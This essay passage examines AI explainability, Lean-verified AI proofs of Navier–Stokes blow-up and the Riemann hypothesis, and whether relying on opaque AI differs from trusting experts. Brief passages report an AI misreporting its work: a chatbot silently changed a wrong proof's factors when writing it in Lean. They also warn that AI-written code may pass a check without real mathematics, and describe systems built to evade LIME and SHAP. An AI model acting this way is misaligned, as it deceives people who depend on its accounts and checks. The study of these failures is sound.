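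Sullivan takes a similar rule from Strevens, that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. She contrasts the ideal gas with the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

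### Simplifying a neural network

Methods for explaining an AI system often build a simpler model of it. LIME is a popular example. Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan application. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the application's features to these outputs, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The largest weights, perhaps on income and existing debt, indicate which features mattered most to the network for applications like this one.

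Critics object that this is mere rationalization. The weighted sum is a very different calculation from the network's own and sometimes gives a different answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that the same objection would count against idealized models throughout science, which nearly everyone agrees can provide understanding. LIME leaves out features that hardly affected the output and highlights the ones that did. In a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher adds that the right idealization depends on the audience.

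Fleisher's reply shows that a false explanation can still be a good one, but not that any particular LIME explanation is more like the ideal gas than like Newton's motionless particles. Sullivan reports a comparison in which the best method of this kind agreed with the network it was explaining only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She also cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who hid the feature that most influenced a system's decisions from LIME and a similar method, SHAP. This worked because the altered copies don't look like real data, so a system can treat them differently. Sullivan concludes that these methods often fail as idealizations, though she thinks researchers can improve them.

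Páez thinks researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation in the scientific sense. Scientific explanations have to be true, and he doubts that anyone can truthfully explain a particular output of a deep network. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher disagree, arguing that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. On Carl Hempel's classic account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. Erasmus and his colleagues treat the network's weights as the laws and the input as the conditions, and deduce the output from them.

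Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that a trained network is not a law of nature. Its weights are a long list of particular facts about one artefact, and nobody can say what most of them have to do with income or debt. This seems right, and the chess case is similar, since the full list of variations in the 549-move win also entails that White wins. Páez also objects that nobody can check which weights the network is using. This is less convincing, because anyone with the network's file can read them, although it is difficult to say what they mean.

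Páez would judge understanding by how successfully a person uses the system, and would allow simplified models that are only "true enough". A doctor or a parole officer who relies on a network doesn't need to become a computer scientist. But a person can use a system successfully without understanding why its conclusions are true, which requires studying the world as well as the system.

### Evidence about the world

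Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, limits what people can understand with the model's help more than opacity does.

She starts with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin will stay where only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. We learn the same thing about segregation whether we run the model with coins or on a computer, and whatever order the coins move in. But Schelling initially had no evidence that real people move house for this reason, so he had shown only how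 segregation could arise. Later research provided limited evidence that they do.

Sullivan applies this to three deep neural networks that she regards as equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained one of them, Deep Patient, on the medical records of over 700,000 people and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on about 76,000 of those patients. Deep Patient improved accuracy by 15%, but did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests the network relies partly on doctors' past decisions to order tests. The network can show that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient develops it.

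Another network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Sullivan thinks people can gain more understanding from this one, because dermatologists have extensive evidence linking the appearance of a mole to melanoma. (The researchers trained it mainly on white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin.) Her last example is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91% of pairs, and a gay woman from a straight woman in 83%. They took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features the network used were grooming and poses for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, so its accuracy doesn't help anyone understand the origins of sexual orientation.

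These cases are good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because comparing equally opaque networks cannot show what a less opaque one would add. Sullivan relies on Schelling's model for that part of the argument, but everyone knows that model's explanatory rule. She accepts that a model would be useless for this purpose if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks people know more than that about deep networks, since developers know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which parts of an image affect the result.

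Beisbart makes a stronger objection in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025). Even when there is excellent evidence that a network accurately tracks *correlations* in the world, and link uncertainty is therefore low, this doesn't give anyone an explanation. With the mole classifier's help, for example, a doctor can explain why a patient needs a biopsy but not why the mole became cancerous.

According to Beisbart, a scientist can understand why something happened by running a network that predicts it only if the network contains a correct explanation, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism, and uses it to make the prediction. The scientist must also know what the explanation is, have good grounds for accepting it, and be able to reason with it. Beisbart compares weather forecasts from a conventional simulation with forecasts from neural networks, which have been almost as accurate and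 sometimes better. Programmers build the equations of fluid motion into the simulation, so they know that it contains an explanation even if they can't follow every step. The developers of the networks used hardly any knowledge of the weather, and they can't tell whether the networks contain an explanation or only very good correlations.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues seem to provide a counterexample. They trained a network on the movements of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. Beisbart answers that they had already built Newton's other laws into the network's design, and calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He allows that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this with a climate model they had trained on data. It reproduced the observed warming when they included the effect of human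 greenhouse gas emissions, but not when they left it out. They didn't need to know much about the model's inner workings, which supports Sullivan's view. But they needed to know that no other important cause had changed along with the emissions, and this takes prior knowledge of the climate.

Stuart describes a kind of understanding that doesn't require an explanation. A person has *pragmatic understanding* of something if she has the skills to manipulate it reliably for her own purposes and deserves credit for acquiring them. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays has this understanding, but someone who merely has good eyesight doesn't. Stuart follows the majority view that current AI systems are not responsible for what they do, so they can't have pragmatic understanding. But he holds that scientists can gain it by using these systems, and that a laboratory that uses AlphaFold,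 for example, has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding.

This is a real gain, and Stuart thinks people often need such skills before they can grasp an explanation at all. But he says the skill is primarily with the tool, and only derivatively with what scientists use it to study. He also credits chemists who believed in phlogiston with pragmatic understanding because they were skilled at producing and measuring combustion, even though they were wrong about why things burn.

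### Telling an explanation from a story

The main danger of a simplified explanation is that it may be a plausible story that has nothing to do with why the conclusion is true. Newton's particles show that such a story can even entail the right result. The cases above suggest a test for telling the two apart:

1. Decide whether the explanation is about the conclusion itself or about how the system reached it.
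2. Use the explanation to predict what would happen in a new case, preferably one where a rival explanation predicts something else.
3. Check the prediction against the thing itself. Asking the system for another explanation doesn't count.
4. Put back some of what the explanation leaves out, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Boyle's law follows from both Newton's explanation, which assumes motionless particles, and the modern account, so it can't be used to choose between them. But when someone opens a bottle of perfume, the smell crosses the room, which wouldn't happen if the particles were motionless. Newton's explanation therefore fails at the third step. The ideal gas model passes that step and, at low pressure, the fourth as well, because adding the forces between molecules hardly changes the answer.

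Sullivan mentions a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow in the background. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a wolf, and someone explains that it recognised the animal's muzzle. That explanation is plausible, and we can test it by showing the network a wolf on grass. If the network answers "dog", snow is the better explanation of how it reached its first answer. But snow doesn't explain why the animal in the first photograph is a wolf. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the system and irrelevant to why its conclusion is true. Conversely, a chatbot's account of the tides may be good physics even if it doesn't describe the calculation that produced it.

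The third step is difficult when people can't reach the conclusion themselves, because they may have no way to check a prediction except with the system itself. This is a serious problem for neural networks, which may be wrong about the new case too. A chess tablebase is reliable enough to do the checking, as it was for Horwitz and Kling's fortress. Someone who claimed to see why White wins in 549 moves could be tested the same way, by writing down which of fifty similar positions she expects to be wins and which draws, and then looking them up.

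## What happens when a proof is verified before anyone understands it?

In *formal verification*, mathematicians write a proof in a formal language and have a small program check that each step follows from the last. This is about as dependable as a tablebase and can be used far beyond chess. In 2026, AI systems began to produce long proofs of famous open problems that passed such a check before any person had followed them. Mathematicians usually expect a proof to show that a theorem is true and to help them see why, but even in school mathematics, a proof can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why.

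### Two proofs about odd numbers

The first five running totals of the odd numbers are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which are all squares. It looks as if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

The usual proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² is by induction. Suppose the formula is right for some number *n*, so that 1 + 3 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1. Adding it to both sides gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². So if the formula is right for one number, it is right for the next. It is right for 1, because 1 = 1², so it is right for 2, then for 3, and so on.

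The other proof uses a picture of dots arranged in a square with *n* rows and *n* columns. Adding a dot to the end of each row, a dot to the foot of each column and one in the empty corner makes the next square. The new dots form an L-shaped border. There are *n* + *n* + 1 of them, which is the next odd number. So starting from a single dot, adding each odd number in turn makes the next square.

Both proofs establish the formula, but the picture also shows that the numbers have to be odd because each border has two equal arms and a corner. Someone who sees this can answer the kind of what-if question that Grimm and Hills care about. If she starts with two dots side by side, one arm of each border is a dot longer than the other, so the borders contain 2, 4, 6 dots and so on, and the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). She can also try the same approach with cubes, where the successive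 layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots. The induction proof suggests none of this, and nobody can begin it without first guessing the formula.

Whether a proof explains a theorem or only establishes it depends partly on the reader. One person may see *n*² + 2*n* + 1 as a square, two arms and a corner that together form a larger square, while another sees only algebra. A long enough proof may establish a theorem without explaining it to anyone.

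### What a Lean check does

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2015, is both a programming language and a program for checking proofs. Its users have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

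Ordinary programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and reject a program that supplies text where it needs a number. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type as well, and a proof of the statement as an item of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that the item has the type its author claims. It happens in stages:

1. A person or an AI system writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
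2. The person or system writes a proof, usually with shortcuts that amount to "use induction" or "do the algebra".
3. A large program, the *elaborator*, expands the shortcuts into a complete proof in a very simple language.
4. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, goes through the expanded proof and checks every step against fixed rules.
5. Lean can then list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which the proof rests. Gaps show up here, because the placeholder for a missing step, the word "sorry", counts as an extra axiom.

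To check the result about odd numbers, the kernel needs only a proof of the first case and a general method for turning a proof for *n* into a proof for *n* + 1, not the square of dots. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

People still have to trust the formal statement, the axioms and the checking program. The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Someone who carelessly wrote the odd numbers as 2*i* − 1, for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, would get the list 0, 1, 3, 5. Lean would accept a valid proof that the first *n* "odd numbers" add up to (*n* − 1)². The axioms are less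 of a worry, since most work in Lean uses the same three standard ones, which few mathematicians dispute.

Lean, the checking program, has had bugs, although its developers claim on its website that its small kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean marked as checked. The developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The usual safeguard, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is to run a proof through several kernels written in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

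Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions about Lean proofs in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He asks whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. He thinks people must ask these questions whenever an AI system wrote the code, because the system may find a way to pass the check without doing the mathematics.

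### Earlier proofs that nobody could survey

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer, which checked more cases than any person could survey. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had until then been able to survey their proofs. He argued that anyone who accepted this one was relying in part on something like an experiment run on a computer.

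William Thurston, a leading geometer, saw the dispute differently in a 1994 essay on proof and progress. He thought few people had doubted the theorem, but that mathematicians still wanted to understand the proof. They want to know why theorems are true and how the ideas fit together, and a certificate doesn't give them this.

Formal verification deals with Tymoczko's worry much better than with Thurston's. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, a panel of twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and was still only 99% certain of it. Hales then launched a project to have a computer check the whole proof, which took until 2014. The check removed the remaining doubt but did not make the proof easier to understand.

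The computer did not work alone in either case. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, suggest that mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. They point out that an AI system's proof may come with no strategy that any human understands.

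### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity, or internal friction, and **f** any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid and the right side is the total force on it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could show whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

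Clay's official description allows four answers, A to D. A and B are proofs that smooth flows last forever without an outside force. C and D are examples of breakdown, in which a smooth outside force **f** may push the fluid. Any flow that blows up can be made to fit the equation by defining **f** as whatever makes the two sides equal, but that **f** will normally blow up too, which the rules forbid. In a valid example, the other terms have to grow without limit and yet cancel so precisely that **f** stays smooth.

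OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal model had found such an example, which establishes C and D. It is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found it, finishing about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens, the chunks of text in which such models write. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify a version in Lean. The written proof was 166 pages long, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost of the computation at between $6 million and $10 million.

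Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the idea behind the approach to two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who worked in Madrid without computers. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows in a cascade whose combined flow blows up. But the flows' combined force was not smooth, so the result did not meet Clay's terms.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, were taking the same approach with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They also used an outside force. According to OpenAI, its researchers began their effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of this work. Buckmaster released his and Alpöge's results late on 7 September, and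 OpenAI announced its own about twelve hours later. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents benefited from his work. OpenAI denies that anyone there, or any agent, saw the work before its release, and it acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. In its September statement, OpenAI also said it was possible but unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

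Two weeks after the announcement, most mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the result but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that nobody could tell from the paper which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. People could describe the vortex, and specialists knew the strategy it came from, but nobody could explain clearly how the terms cancel so precisely, which was the step Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been missing.

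Lean verified Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof before it was written in a form other researchers could follow. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read. After the verification, Scientific American reports, the two men began to work through the steps one at a time and rewrite them more clearly. Before they had finished, they heard that OpenAI knew of their progress, and they decided to publish what they had.

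### When the paper and the code disagree

Mathematicians trusted the Navier–Stokes result because of the Lean code, but they tried to learn from the paper. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code doesn't formalise the paper's argument.

Researchers first gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem, that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 but *p*(0) is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. The successful check therefore did not support the written proof.

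The discrepancies in OpenAI's proof are less blatant. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the nearest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The difference matters because the code reaches its weaker result by a different calculation. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different formulas for a limit on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments. Bastounis and his colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they do not claim it is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

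A mathematician who spends months on the 166 pages, hoping to learn why the fluid blows up, may be studying an unverified argument. If a step seems wrong, she may not know whether she has misunderstood it or found an error.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their argument is about all possible texts, but people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. *Unit* (2026), a paper on a new proof checker, proposes making that comparison easier by matching each idea in the written proof to one named definition in the code and each lemma to one declaration, so that a reader could move between them.

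The problem grew in early October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Fewer than half came with Lean code, and three of those without it were retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counted about 38 of the 290 results with code where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

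Lean's own experts were uneasy about the speed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed a large, coordinated effort but feared that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI kept this proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not check it or read an explanation of it.

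### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the inputs at which a certain function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

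Lean specialists checked the code within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the one in Mathlib. Lean's kernel and several other checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland at MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

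This confirmation is about as strong as it gets, but almost nobody understands the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), even Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the checks and found no errors, has published a draft explanation of the methods, and others are looking for shorter arguments. As of 22 November, Clay still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

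Mathematicians can use the result immediately. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding why the hypothesis is true.

Nobody knows yet whether the proof contains anything to understand, and its length doesn't settle the question. It may resemble the 549-move win, where the only derivation we have is a vast list. Or it may contain a few new ideas that somebody could explain in fifty pages, as the Lean and Mathlib communities evidently hope. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved and understood in the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.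 Unlike with Fermat, any understanding of the Riemann proof will have to come after the check.

### What human authors answer for

A few months before these proofs appeared, mathematicians had tried to settle who should be responsible for such work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference in Leiden. The working group published it on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

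The values set out in the declaration include that proofs give the highest degree of certainty and explain why their conclusions are true, and that named authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. When researchers use automated methods, the declaration places responsibility for both the correctness and the adequacy of the arguments "exclusively with the human authors". The group also urged journals and learned societies to demand high standards of automated work, for instance by requiring a human description of the central arguments. It warned that the translation between computer code and ordinary mathematics was a weak point in formalisations, four months before Bastounis and his colleagues found the mismatch in OpenAI's proof.

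Alpöge can meet part of this standard very well. If someone asks why he believes the Riemann hypothesis is true, he can point to better evidence than most authors have for their theorems. But he cannot fully vouch for the adequacy of the arguments, since he doesn't yet understand all of them. OpenAI's researchers can answer for their Navier–Stokes theorem by citing the Lean code, but the code gives them no basis for vouching for the arguments in the paper they released with it. The declaration asks authors to take responsibility for both the result and the reasoning, and formal verification alone only lets them do so for the result.

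### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, offer the most detailed proposal for living with this gap. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers, and ask whether people would still have a reason to do science. They assume AI is already more accurate and efficient than human researchers, so that their argument doesn't rely on its present faults.

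Some researchers believe one indispensable aim of science is for humanity to understand the world collectively and durably. They divide this understanding into three capacities. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, with its assumptions, methods and limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. *Capability retention* means that the community keeps the skills to carry on without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Different people may hold different parts of the understanding, but people must hold it and pass it on to the next generation.

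They give three different kinds of reasons for valuing understanding. First, following Pritchard and Kvanvig, they hold that understanding is worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge it brings. Second, it helps a community anticipate and correct failures, including those of its AI systems. Third, a society that cannot understand what it relies on cannot contest it, and so does not really govern itself.

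A *verified finding*, in their terms, is one that people have checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes an *understood finding* when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Even a mathematician who checks a proof line by line may have only a verified finding. Heidari and Mohseni think her position is closer to relying on a trustworthy witness than to grasping the result. They propose four rules:

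- A paper that reports a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that depends on a finding nobody understands should say so.
- Funders and universities should treat the work of explaining such findings as research in its own right, and pay for it and credit it.
- This work should begin with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that bear on decisions about human ends.

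They also allow an exception for emergencies. When a faster answer would save many lives, for example, researchers may hand the investigation and even its interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to do it. The researchers must disclose that they did this, and explaining the results must take priority afterwards. Humans must still choose the questions and decide what the answers mean for them. Neither 2026 proof would have qualified, since no lives depended on the answer and the hurry over Navier–Stokes came from competition.

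The rules would have helped with the 722 manuscripts, because readers could have seen from a label on each one whether anyone understood it. The second rule would be harder to follow. If hundreds of existing theorems no longer have to assume the Riemann hypothesis, each will rest on a proof that almost nobody understands, and so will anything derived from them. The rules also bind only people who accept them, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientific norms do not bind AI companies as they do researchers. When OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians in September, it specified that the group would not advise it on how fast to go.

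### What does understanding cost?

One objection is that understanding takes time and money. If AI could find a cure years sooner, insisting that people lead the research would lead to avoidable deaths. Heidari and Mohseni answer that they want to control what scientists record as understood, and leave society free to use what works. Doctors can prescribe a drug that has passed clinical trials while others work out why it helps. They add that when people use things nobody understands, they lose the ability to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme, they say, humanity's survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. They admit that this doesn't fully answer the objection, since money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones.

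The first answer works better for using a result than for the research that produces it. By Heidari and Mohseni's test, researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the community can still independently understand the resulting claims. If that means understand them now, Alpöge should not have let Claude get ahead of him, and mathematicians would have no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Heidari and Mohseni would probably reject this conclusion, because they approve of companies that release machine-checkable proofs openly and fund efforts to understand them. So "can" should be read as "could, with enough work". But nobody knows in advance whether people could understand a proof of millions of lines, even with enough work.

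Their point about foreseeing consequences is also weaker in mathematics than elsewhere. A drug may harm patients unlike those in the trials, and the neural network that replaced part of a climate model failed once the sea was warm enough. But a theorem holds in every case its statement covers, so people can tell where it stops applying by reading the statement carefully, even if they don't understand the proof.

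Mathematicians mainly lose the method. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the existence of a blow-up has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine points out. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would provide "a new toolkit" for complicated flows, which might improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. A yes or no from Lean doesn't provide that toolkit. In this case, understanding the proof seems worth the effort, because the answer alone has little value.

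Heidari and Mohseni's own starting point limits this defence. If AI really is better than people at every research task, it may also be better at making the next tools, and the best route to a safer aircraft wing might not require any human understanding. Mathematicians could then no longer defend their understanding as the quickest way to further results. They would have to say that it is valuable in itself or that a society needs it to govern its own affairs. The need for self-government seems a much better reason to understand drugs, weapons and banking systems than to understand the zeros of a function.

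### Has understanding always been lost?

The other objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Few physicists can derive every result their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when some people gave up a task in the past, others, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually still understood it. An AI system can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can perform the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise catch its errors.

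The first reply applies better to a craft that dies out than to a new theorem. No mathematician ever understood why the Riemann hypothesis is true, so Claude's proof took no understanding away. Heidari and Mohseni treat a growing gap between verified and understood findings as a sign of dependence on AI. It may be one, but it need not mean that people understand less. Suppose mathematicians come to understand a hundred new theorems a year, and AI systems begin to add nine hundred that nobody understands. Only a tenth of new theorems are then understood, though mathematicians are learning as much as before.

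The real danger is that people will learn less mathematics, because students stop acquiring the skills or nobody will pay for slow work on a question that a machine has answered. Heidari and Mohseni cite some evidence that skills can suffer, an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving a significant amount of time. One experiment with programmers cannot show what will happen to mathematics. Chess offers some comfort, because it has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, although chess players, unlike mathematicians, never had to persuade funders that their work was useful.

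The second reply fits some fields better than others. In formal mathematics, AI doesn't do all of the checking. Lean's kernel is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, and people had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude began. A biologist who asks an AI system to design an experiment, interpret the data and review the paper has no comparable check.

To address this loss of skill, Heidari and Mohseni want doctoral students to do the central tasks of their field without AI until they are competent. They would have examiners test this by asking students to defend their methods aloud, analyse data on the spot and criticise work they have never seen. They don't think universities should police whether students used AI, because nobody can verify it. But an examiner can find out whether a student can explain a proof, whoever or whatever produced it.

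## Is depending on an opaque AI different from depending on a human expert?

People rarely have to explain the things they rely on, except in exams. Hardwig (1985) began the current philosophical debate about this in *Epistemic Dependence* by admitting how much he believed without having the evidence. For example, he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that relativity physics is correct. He could have gathered the evidence for some of these beliefs, but life is too short to do so for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for relativity. He argued that if such beliefs are irrational, people become less rational as their culture learns more.

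Hardwig argues that a layperson has a good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. She relies on what she knows about the expert, such as his training and his standing among other experts, and she may even trust one doctor's word about another. But Hardwig insists that this chain of trust must end with someone who has evidence about the matter itself, because nobody can establish a truth just by finding out what other people believe.

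Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, which five groups in different places then analysed. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters could not have revised the theory, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or only the whole group knows it.

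People who rely on an AI system without understanding why its conclusions are true are doing what they already do whenever they rely on an expert. The difference may be that, with an AI, it is not clear that anyone at the end of the chain of reliance has the evidence.

### Trust and reliance

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this makes an important difference. Her argument has six steps:

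1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they are not able to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they trust those colleagues and have good grounds for doing so.
3. Only someone who can take responsibility for her actions is a proper object of this kind of trust.
4. An instrument cannot take responsibility, so scientists who use one they don't understand must trust the people who built it and do understand it.
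5. With many AI systems, nobody can know everything that matters about how the system reaches its results, and that includes the developers.
6. So there is nobody to trust in the required way, and scientists who rely on such a system do so blindly.

The argument depends on a distinction between trust and reliance that Koskinen takes from the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone relies on his car to start in the morning and is disappointed if it doesn't. If a friend promises him a lift and doesn't bother to come, he may also feel betrayed. Scientists need to trust each other in this stronger sense because a colleague could fake data, cut corners or steal an idea. They also have to trust that each other's value judgements are reasonable, such as how many false alarms to accept for each case a test misses. Their trust isn't unconditional, because training, peer review and written records help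 keep scientists honest, although these safeguards also depend on honest people.

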